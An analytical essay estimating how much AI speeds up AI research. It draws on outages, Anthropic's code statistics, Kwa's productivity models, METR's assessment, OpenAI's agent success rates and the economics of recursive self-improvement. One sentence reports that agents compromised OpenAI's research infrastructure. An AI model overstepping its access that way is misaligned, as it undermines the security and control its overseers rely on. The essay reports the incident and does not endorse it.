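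A more recent interruption affected a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5. The US government placed export controls on it on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone until 1 July because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used this suspension to compare 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the older Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Among the first group's pull requests that named a model, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to less than 1% during it. Yet the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened about as many pull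 requests per day during the suspension (5.0) as before the model's release (4.8).

Most of the developers switched to Opus 4.8, so this is evidence about removing the latest model, not about removing AI. More than 90% of pull requests were already successful before Fable 5 came out, which left the measure little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had approved 95% of the merged changes themselves. A better model might have saved them time or produced better code without affecting this measure. Three days was too short for anyone to reorganise their work around Fable 5. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the loss from removing a new model could grow as people learn to give it harder work.

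Outages are usually even shorter, and people notice them immediately. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during ChatGPT outages. After a brief Claude outage one February, a startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90% (NDTV, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*). The figure isn't a measurement, but a loss that large is possible for an hour or two, since people may stop and wait.

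METR's example of the engineer shows why an interruption like this is a poor guide to the long-run loss. With AI, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. If AI is unavailable only on Monday, the engineer can write eight documents that day and sixteen pull requests on Tuesday. A study that counted only Monday's pull requests would find a 100% loss, while one that counted all output over both days would find none. If AI never came back, the engineer would eventually have to write pull requests by hand, and the loss in value would be 29%.

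A short interruption can also overstate the loss because people haven't had time to adapt. But it can miss slower damage, such as the decline in learning new languages that Bonabi and colleagues found. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so even a precise estimate from a one-day outage could be far above or below the long-run loss.

METR has suggested a way to combine the realism of an outage with a longer period without AI. Its survey asked people how much they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. The answers varied enormously, and employees may undervalue the tools because much of the benefit goes to their employers. METR would therefore like to ask employers a similar question. It would also like to take some respondents' AI away for the month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. If researchers chose those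 respondents at random and measured their work, they would also learn what people produce after several weeks without AI, when postponing work no longer helps much.

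## From faster tasks to faster research

Milestones for AI research concern the progress of a whole company or field, but trials and surveys mostly measure how fast one person works. A gain in individual speed usually shrinks at each step towards faster overall progress, because each step also depends on other things. Researchers who code faster produce more code, but may not become much more productive. More productive researchers produce more research if their laboratory has the computing power to test their ideas. More research makes AI improve faster, but AI also improves because companies train it with more computing power.

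Computer scientists describe the basic problem with Amdahl's law, a formula for programs in which only some parts run faster. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose researchers spend half of their time coding and AI makes coding 8 times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, an uplift of 1.78×. Even instant coding would raise the uplift only to 2×, so the AI-removal loss could not exceed 50%.

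Anthropic has run into this limit. Human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code, and its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Researchers who can code much faster will probably write more code for each project, and the extra code may have some value. An estimate of their uplift therefore has to account for how much code they produce and how useful it is.

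### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the company's main codebase) 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

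Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The remaining 20% would be up to 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to merge in total. This remainder includes automatically generated code and lines by Claude that Anthropic's tracking missed, so it doesn't mean people are typing more than before.

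Anthropic says the 8× figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. METR (2026) also warned in a July note that research productivity is hard to infer from the amount of code.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attempted that mapping in another July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. By researcher uplift he means the speed-up in all of a researcher's work that would be as good as having AI. Greenblatt asks for much the same number in his survey question, but Kwa calculates it from the code.

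In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output Y depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of everything else, N:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes, pessimistically, that AI helps only with code, so N stays the same. If code output rises by a factor of M, researcher uplift is:

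U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Losing AI would then cut a researcher's output by 65%. Amdahl's law gave only 1.78× for the same eightfold speed-up because it requires code and other work in fixed proportions. In Kwa's formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test many versions of an idea instead of thinking longer about which one to test.

The formula is the σ = 1 case of the CES function, and nobody knows the true σ between code and the rest of AI research. This would matter a lot if we knew only that each hour of coding had become 8 times as productive, because uplift would be 2.2× with σ at 0.5 and 4.5× with σ at 2. But Anthropic measured how much code people merged, which also depends on how much time they chose to spend coding. Kwa assumes that they divide their time to produce the most research, so he can work out, for each σ, how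 much faster coding must have become to produce 8 times as much code.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speed-up is large enough | | |
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

With σ at 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would move time away from coding. They could have produced 8 times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times as fast. With σ at 2, extra code is a good substitute for other work, so they would spend most of their time coding, and a 4.8× speed-up would be enough to produce that much code. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the larger speed-up applies to code that is less useful.

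How closely these effects cancel depends on M. Near σ = 1, Kwa shows that raising σ by a small amount Δσ changes the logarithm of uplift by approximately:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δσ

The squared term is positive because a higher σ makes extra code more valuable. The other term is negative because a higher σ implies a smaller speed-up per hour. They cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so uplift changes by about 2% per unit of σ.

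Kwa calls this a "fun mathematical coincidence", and it won't last if code output keeps growing. At 50 times the old output, his equations give an uplift of 3.7× if σ is 0.5 and 13.5× if σ is 2.

The estimate is also much more sensitive to β than to σ. An eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of exactly 2× if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4× if they spent two thirds. Kwa says he is very unsure about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

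He also uses the model to argue that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. With σ at zero, code output could at most double. But this argument relies on people dividing their time well. Someone who is confident that research needs code and judgement in nearly fixed proportions could conclude that much of the new code isn't helping research.

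### Why the extra code may be worth less

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick script for a chart, more than high-stakes code, such as the software for a large experiment. Kwa's second model separates the two. He assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is 8 times as fast to write, high-stakes code is twice as fast. He also assumes the two are poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.5).

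| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33× |
| 70% | 13.8× | 2.4× | 2.39× |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49× |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66× |

Uplift is lower than in the simple version because more of the new code is the less valuable kind. In the top row, the total amount of code rises 8×, but its value rises only about 5.4×. The result also depends more on σ than before. In that row, it varies by about 11% either way as the σ between the two kinds of code goes from 0.5 to 2.

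Both models count a line of AI-written code as equal to a human-written line of the same kind. Kwa thinks three objections to this approach could plausibly bring the uplift below 2×.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and this verbosity is the easiest factor to quantify. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were 1.83 times as long with AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's code, its 8× would represent only 4.4 times as much code by the old standard, and the second model would give an uplift of 1.84× to 2.08×.

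Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the 8× figure by more than a factor of about two. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them, so most of the later rise must have another cause. He adds that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

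People may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Uplift could be under 2× if AI makes such code more than 20 times as fast to write but the code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. The code must have some value if people choose their work sensibly, because a task that AI speeds up by less than 25× is worth doing only if the code is worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand.

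Kwa also worries that people don't choose their work sensibly. Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than is good for their research. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but he expects it to grow as AI gets faster.

He considers two other explanations unlikely. One is that AI greatly speeds up a small amount of low-stakes code and hardly affects anything else. The other is a change in who counts as a contributor, since Anthropic includes anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. For example, the average could rise if people who rarely code had stopped altogether.

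Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2× is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose, and half of what remains after adjusting for that has very little value, engineers are producing only around 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6×.

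With β at 0.5, uplift reaches 2× only if there is at least 4 times as much useful code. For that to hold, verbosity and low-value code together must inflate the total by no more than a factor of two. The central estimate for verbosity alone is close to that limit, so the evidence from code doesn't establish that uplift exceeds 2×. Help with other work could still raise uplift above 2×. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would increase from 2.83× to 3.22×.

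### Research also needs computing power

Even if every researcher at a laboratory became 2.83 times as productive, its research wouldn't speed up that much, because ideas need testing and experiments use scarce computing power. Kwa converts one into the other with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

Research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83× makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5×, which Kwa thinks basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

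In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, a level that matters for its safety policy, yet Kwa was estimating an uplift above 2×. Both could be right, since they measured different steps in the conversion.

Greenblatt's exponents are based on an assumed σ of 1 between labour and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates of σ from data on four AI companies, one far below 1 and the other far above it. The next table keeps Greenblatt's weights and varies σ.

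| Researcher uplift | Research speed-up, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83× | 1.55× | 1.77× | 1.89× |
| 10× | 1.98× | 3.55× | 4.79× |
| Unlimited | 2.22× | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The uncertainty about σ matters fairly little at Kwa's level of uplift, but at an uplift of 10×, research could go twice or almost five times as fast, depending on σ.

Computing power has also grown, by what Kwa estimates is about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research input by 1.6 each year even if AI gives researchers no help. Removing the AI wouldn't undo this growth, so a company can speed up a great deal from one year to the next while its AI-removal loss stays modest.

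### From research to the pace of AI progress

Greenblatt estimated that in April 2026 AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive but sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15× to 1.2×, which corresponds to an AI-removal loss of 13% to 17%.

Redwood Research gives three reasons for the gap. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training AI, requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. Algorithmic progress also accounts for only perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

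Greenblatt doesn't show the calculation, but his later exponents lead to a similar result. Speeding up all research labour by 1.6× would make algorithmic progress about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, overall progress would be 1.18 to 1.24 times as fast. The estimate falls a little further because some of the labour isn't engineering.

The last step in the chain that starts with Anthropic's code is to apply the same shares to Kwa's simple estimate. The table attributes the whole rise in code to AI.

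| What is measured | With AI, relative to without it | AI-removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8× | 88% |
| A researcher's output | 2.83× | 65% |
| The laboratory's algorithmic research | 1.77× | 44% |
| Overall AI progress | 1.46× to 1.62× | 32% to 38% |

Most of the fall happens in the first step, where the evidence is also most open to dispute. With Rush's figure of about 2.5 times as much real code, the last row would be 1.17× to 1.23×, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

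The AI Futures Project expresses the effect of AI on research as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI makes as much algorithmic progress in two months as it would in three without AI. This excludes gains from larger training runs. The multiplier is a form of uplift that measures the speed of research at one moment, so a company that kept a multiplier of 1.5 for years would not necessarily accelerate any further.

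Lifland and colleagues base their figure of about 1.7× for Anthropic on how fast the company's models are improving, not on how much code its engineers write.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

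METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. The estimate fell to 1.4× when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

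This compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas an AI-removal loss compares it with what it would be today without AI. To convert the first comparison into the second, METR had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It tentatively puts AI's share at about 80%, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

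If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, it made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which matches Lifland and colleagues' figure. Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also concerns well-specified tasks with clear answers. If AI helps Anthropic most in improving its models at such tasks, the index will overstate progress on messier work.

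Cotra works backwards to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers if the pace of overall progress has doubled. Since algorithms are only part of that progress, she estimates that they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. She gives labour and experimental computing power equal weight, which means an exponent of 0.5 for labour. Researcher uplift must therefore be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4× to 9×.

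She thinks today's uplift must be even higher, perhaps 10×, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement then takes more work, but the number of people at Anthropic is growing at about the same rate as before, so AI has to do the extra work. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from internal models at around 12×. That is close to her estimate, but it is weak confirmation because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

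Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was only about 2.5×. Some of the difference could be real, because Anthropic has better models now and Kwa counted only the help that AI gives with code. But squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was nearer 1.3× or 3×. If all of it were due to AI, Cotra's method with Greenblatt's shares would imply an initial researcher uplift of about 2× for an acceleration of 1.3×, and 12× to 19× for an acceleration of 3×. METR's finding is therefore much better evidence that research at Anthropic has accelerated than of how productive each researcher has become.

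### Code, experiments and capabilities at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for several steps of the chain, but they all measure inputs to research. According to its September report, coding agents' total running time in the research organisation was below total human working time before June 2026, but had reached 3.1 times human working time by mid-August. By then, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were using over $7,000.

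Researchers were also contributing code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Experiments are closer to research output than code is. Experiments per person rose as researchers adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. If experiments and computing power per person had both doubled, for example, the added computing power might explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

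OpenAI's November report treats lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as outputs. Only the index measures how good the models are, while the code and experiments are means of improving them.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that the November figures cast doubt on METR's conclusions about Anthropic. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen enough that one might naively infer an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it should have clearly accelerated OpenAI too.

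The argument has some force against treating tokens or lines of code as research, but it is weaker as evidence about the pace of progress. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, so better researchers might run the same number of experiments but make them larger or choose them better. Comparing the two companies' capability indices would be a fairer test, if the comparison accounted for the growth in each company's computing power.

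### When faster research feeds back into better AI

Better AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, so the last step of the chain leads back to the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote with seven other economists, aims to help determine whether this loop will make progress accelerate. Whitfill and Cunningham discuss the paper in a note published by METR (2026).

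"Recursive self-improvement" can describe almost any technology that contributes to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would speed up progress even with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't by itself meet this definition, because the company was adding people and chips.

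Whether a loop can sustain itself depends on its elasticities, here meaning the percentage by which each quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI makes research labour 2% more productive. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research effort then rises by 1.1%. If the same improvement also makes the next one 1% harder to find, research effort has grown slightly faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up by about 0.1% and can keep accelerating with the same people and chips. But if the improvement made labour only 1.5% more productive, research effort would rise by about 0.8%, and progress would slow down.

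Cunningham and colleagues stress that, for the loop to work, algorithms that make training more efficient have to produce AI that is better at finding more such algorithms. A discovery that halved the cost of training a model would contribute little to the loop if the savings were spent on teaching the model skills that are useless for research.

They also distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from full automation of AI research, which some writers treat as enough to cause such acceleration. If AI did all of the research labour in the second example above, the human-removal loss would be zero, but progress would still slow down unless the company kept adding chips.

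## Measuring output without humans: how far AI agents get alone

Trials can take AI away from people for a few hours, but AI companies are unlikely to dismiss their researchers, and even a short trial without them would be risky. OpenAI imposed security restrictions in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it has good reason not to leave agents unsupervised for a month.

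The evidence on the human-removal loss therefore comes from much smaller removals, in which people stay out of a single task, or out of a project once they have set it up, while the rest of the company keeps working as usual.

### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete a research task without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. The table shows the estimates it published in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

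| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depends on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

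Researchers choose which tasks to hand to an agent, and they have little reason to hand over work they expect it to get wrong. The 46% success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI would still get 46% of those tasks done without people, or that its human-removal loss would be 54%. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and its agent can do 23 of them. In March, the team doesn't know which 23, so it hands over all 100 and the success rate is 23%. By October, it has learned what the agent is good at, and it hands over only 50 tasks, including all 23. The success rate is now 46%, although the agent hasn't improved.

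OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust their agents may give them harder tasks of the same length. Models improved a great deal between March and October, so better delegation probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it explains.

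The success rate also does not measure the human work of noticing each problem, deciding it was worth solving and describing it to the agent. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August.

An agent's success rate on whole projects can also be far lower than its success rate on single tasks. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each taking a person three hours, and every task has to succeed. An agent with a 46% chance at each task and only one attempt at each would finish the project about once in 2,400 tries. Even at 79% per task, it would finish fewer than one project in ten.

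Retrying would raise the agent's chance of finishing the project from almost zero to 98% if it recognised its failures and could make up to ten independent attempts at each task. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail every time. An agent that doesn't notice a failure will also build later tasks on top of it. The success rate doesn't show how much retrying would help, because it doesn't separate failures caused by bad luck from those caused by missing ability.

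Success rates also depend on how success is judged. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI, 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude. For that figure, Claude itself judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The two companies' tasks and methods differ too much for the gap to indicate whose agents are better.

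### Human help and the "research intern"

People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July 2026, but that count includes both brief corrections and rescues. Some interventions were probably unnecessary, since a researcher watching an agent may correct it when it would have recovered by itself. Without people, some of these tasks would therefore have failed, while others would only have taken longer.

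In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or require the system to choose its own problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers".

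OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also describes as working under human supervision. It could therefore meet both goals while its human-removal loss was still 100%.

Anthropic tracks how much of each kind of work AI does, rather than how often it succeeds. For the index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale that Epoch AI proposed.

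In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and the index behind these figures weights tasks by human working time (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

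The zero describes how Anthropic chooses to work, and the company may well supervise tasks that Claude could finish alone. A change of policy could raise the figure without any change in the model. The zero would imply a human-removal loss of 100% only if every task needed a supervisor.

### A project with only the direction set by people

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that left much more to the agents. A group of them worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

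The score for a method is the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

Share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other and tried again.

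The agents had much more working time than the humans. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so they would have needed about ten weeks to match the agents' total, and they might have recovered far more of the gap by then. But the agents cost only about $22.50 an hour, much less than a skilled researcher, and a company could run them in parallel instead of waiting ten weeks.

For this one project, the result looks like parity. Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves and that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role. But that role included choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The scoring rules matter a great deal because a reliable score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. Most research questions don't come with a reliable score, and finding a good measure is often a large part of the work.

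The winning method also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Perhaps the agents had found a method that worked only for the models in the experiment, which is a common result of optimising hard against one score. A company without people would need agents that noticed this and chose a better test. The experiment therefore removed people from the middle of the project, but people still picked the question at the beginning and decided how much the answer was worth at the end.

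### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested part of that missing judgement directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

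Anthropic tested models on 129 moments it had deliberately picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. To account for this selection, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

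How good the AI would be across a whole investigation depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so in a share f of their decisions, and we use 64% and 20% for the two kinds of moment, the judge would prefer the AI's step this often:

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

The AI would do better on most decisions only if f, the share of decisions in which researchers choose badly, were above about 68%. Skilled people seem unlikely to choose badly that often, so the tests together suggest that a typical researcher still chose better than the model in early 2026.

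The calculation is rough, because ordinary decisions fall between a clear mistake and a strong move. The judge's hindsight also exaggerates the difference between the two sets. In one set, the judge could see that the researcher's detour had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's alternative, which might have gone badly too. In the other, the judge could see that the researcher's step had worked.

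Bad suggestions also do more damage when no people are involved. A researcher can ignore a poor idea from Claude and lose only a minute, but an agent working alone would act on it and make its next decision from a worse position. However, agents can run several investigations at once and abandon the ones that fail. They may not need to match people's judgement if experiments are cheap enough, but computing power for large training runs is expensive.

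More recent accounts from OpenAI are mixed. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

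Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because AI rarely advances through sudden breakthroughs. In its view, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If so, people could set directions, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to AI.

This is a good argument that AI can speed up research while people remain, but it doesn't show that removing them would reduce output by only a single-digit percentage. In the three-step project described earlier, choosing directions took only a fifth of the original hours, yet removing the people reduced output by 85% when the AI was ten times slower at that step. The claim about incremental progress is more relevant to what happens without people, because it implies that AI could keep research going for some time without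 good judgement about new directions.

### Fast starts and diminishing returns

It is hard to tell from a single project how long AI could keep going without humans. Early evidence came from METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which compared agents with human experts on seven realistic machine learning research tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts. With two hours per task, every agent METR tested did better than the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time, and with eight hours they narrowly beat the best agent.

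Those agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the point at which people overtake AI has certainly moved. In a similar but narrower test, Anthropic has every new model make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that real training could become 52 times as fast.

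In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work alone for about two days on improving the training of a small language model, in experiments of about five minutes each. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's old GPT-2 model by about 11%. Karpathy had tuned the same code by hand and missed these improvements. He considered them real but not groundbreaking, since many were adjustments to existing settings and one was a change of random seed.

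The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer history of results. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. People and agents can both submit improvements, and each new record starts from the previous one. METR analysed the contest in April 2026, classifying contributions as human or agent, to see what such public challenges can show about faster AI research.

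By that spring, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 records since May 2024. Only four recent improvements were labeled as AI-assisted. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster software library and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the graphics processor and saved about 0.9%. By contrast, the human-designed training method Muon had cut the time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers later used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters.

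On a proportional scale, the two AI contributions account for less than 1% of the total 32-fold improvement. This figure understates what AI can do, partly because agents joined late, when people had already found most of the large improvements. Contestants may also have used AI without saying so. Still, counting only the number of changes the agents found would greatly overestimate their share of the progress.

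Tom Cunningham drew on this record and similar ones to argue that agents alone may advance research and then stall. He compared research to picking apples, where a new model quickly collects the improvements within its reach and more agents or more hours then add very little. Two agents therefore achieve less than two people, even though one agent may achieve as much as one person. Reading the evidence "very loosely", he estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional effort before they needed a stronger model or better tools.

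On this view, the cheapest strategy is to spend on agents first and switch to people once the easy gains run out. People then find a deeper improvement, such as Muon, which gives the agents new details to improve. Overall progress would look smooth even though agents and people depended on each other, because companies release new models frequently and people's discoveries keep creating work for agents.

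Cunningham's argument also implies that an experiment's result depends on who has already worked on the code. An agent will find plenty of easy improvements in code that only people have worked on, but will achieve much less if agents have already worked on it. AI companies use agents every day, so most of the easy improvements would already be gone on the day the researchers left.

The human-removal loss would then depend on how long the test lasted. Suppose people and AI together make 10 units of progress a month. After the people leave, the agents alone make 10 units in the first month. Each month's discoveries help them train a better model, which makes r times as much progress the next month. If r is zero, the agents make no progress after the first month. The table gives the loss in total progress since the people left.

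| Time without people | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 67% | 42% | 10% |
| 1 year | 92% | 83% | 40% |
| 5 years | 98% | 97% | 83% |

With r at 0.9, the company satisfies Cotra's 25% definition in a three-month test and misses it in a one-year test. If r equalled 1, the agents would never slow down and the loss would stay at zero. Above 1, they would speed up, as in the self-sustaining loop that Cunningham and colleagues analysed. No published experiment has run long enough to measure r. Measuring it would require agents to train a better version of themselves and then let that version do the research.

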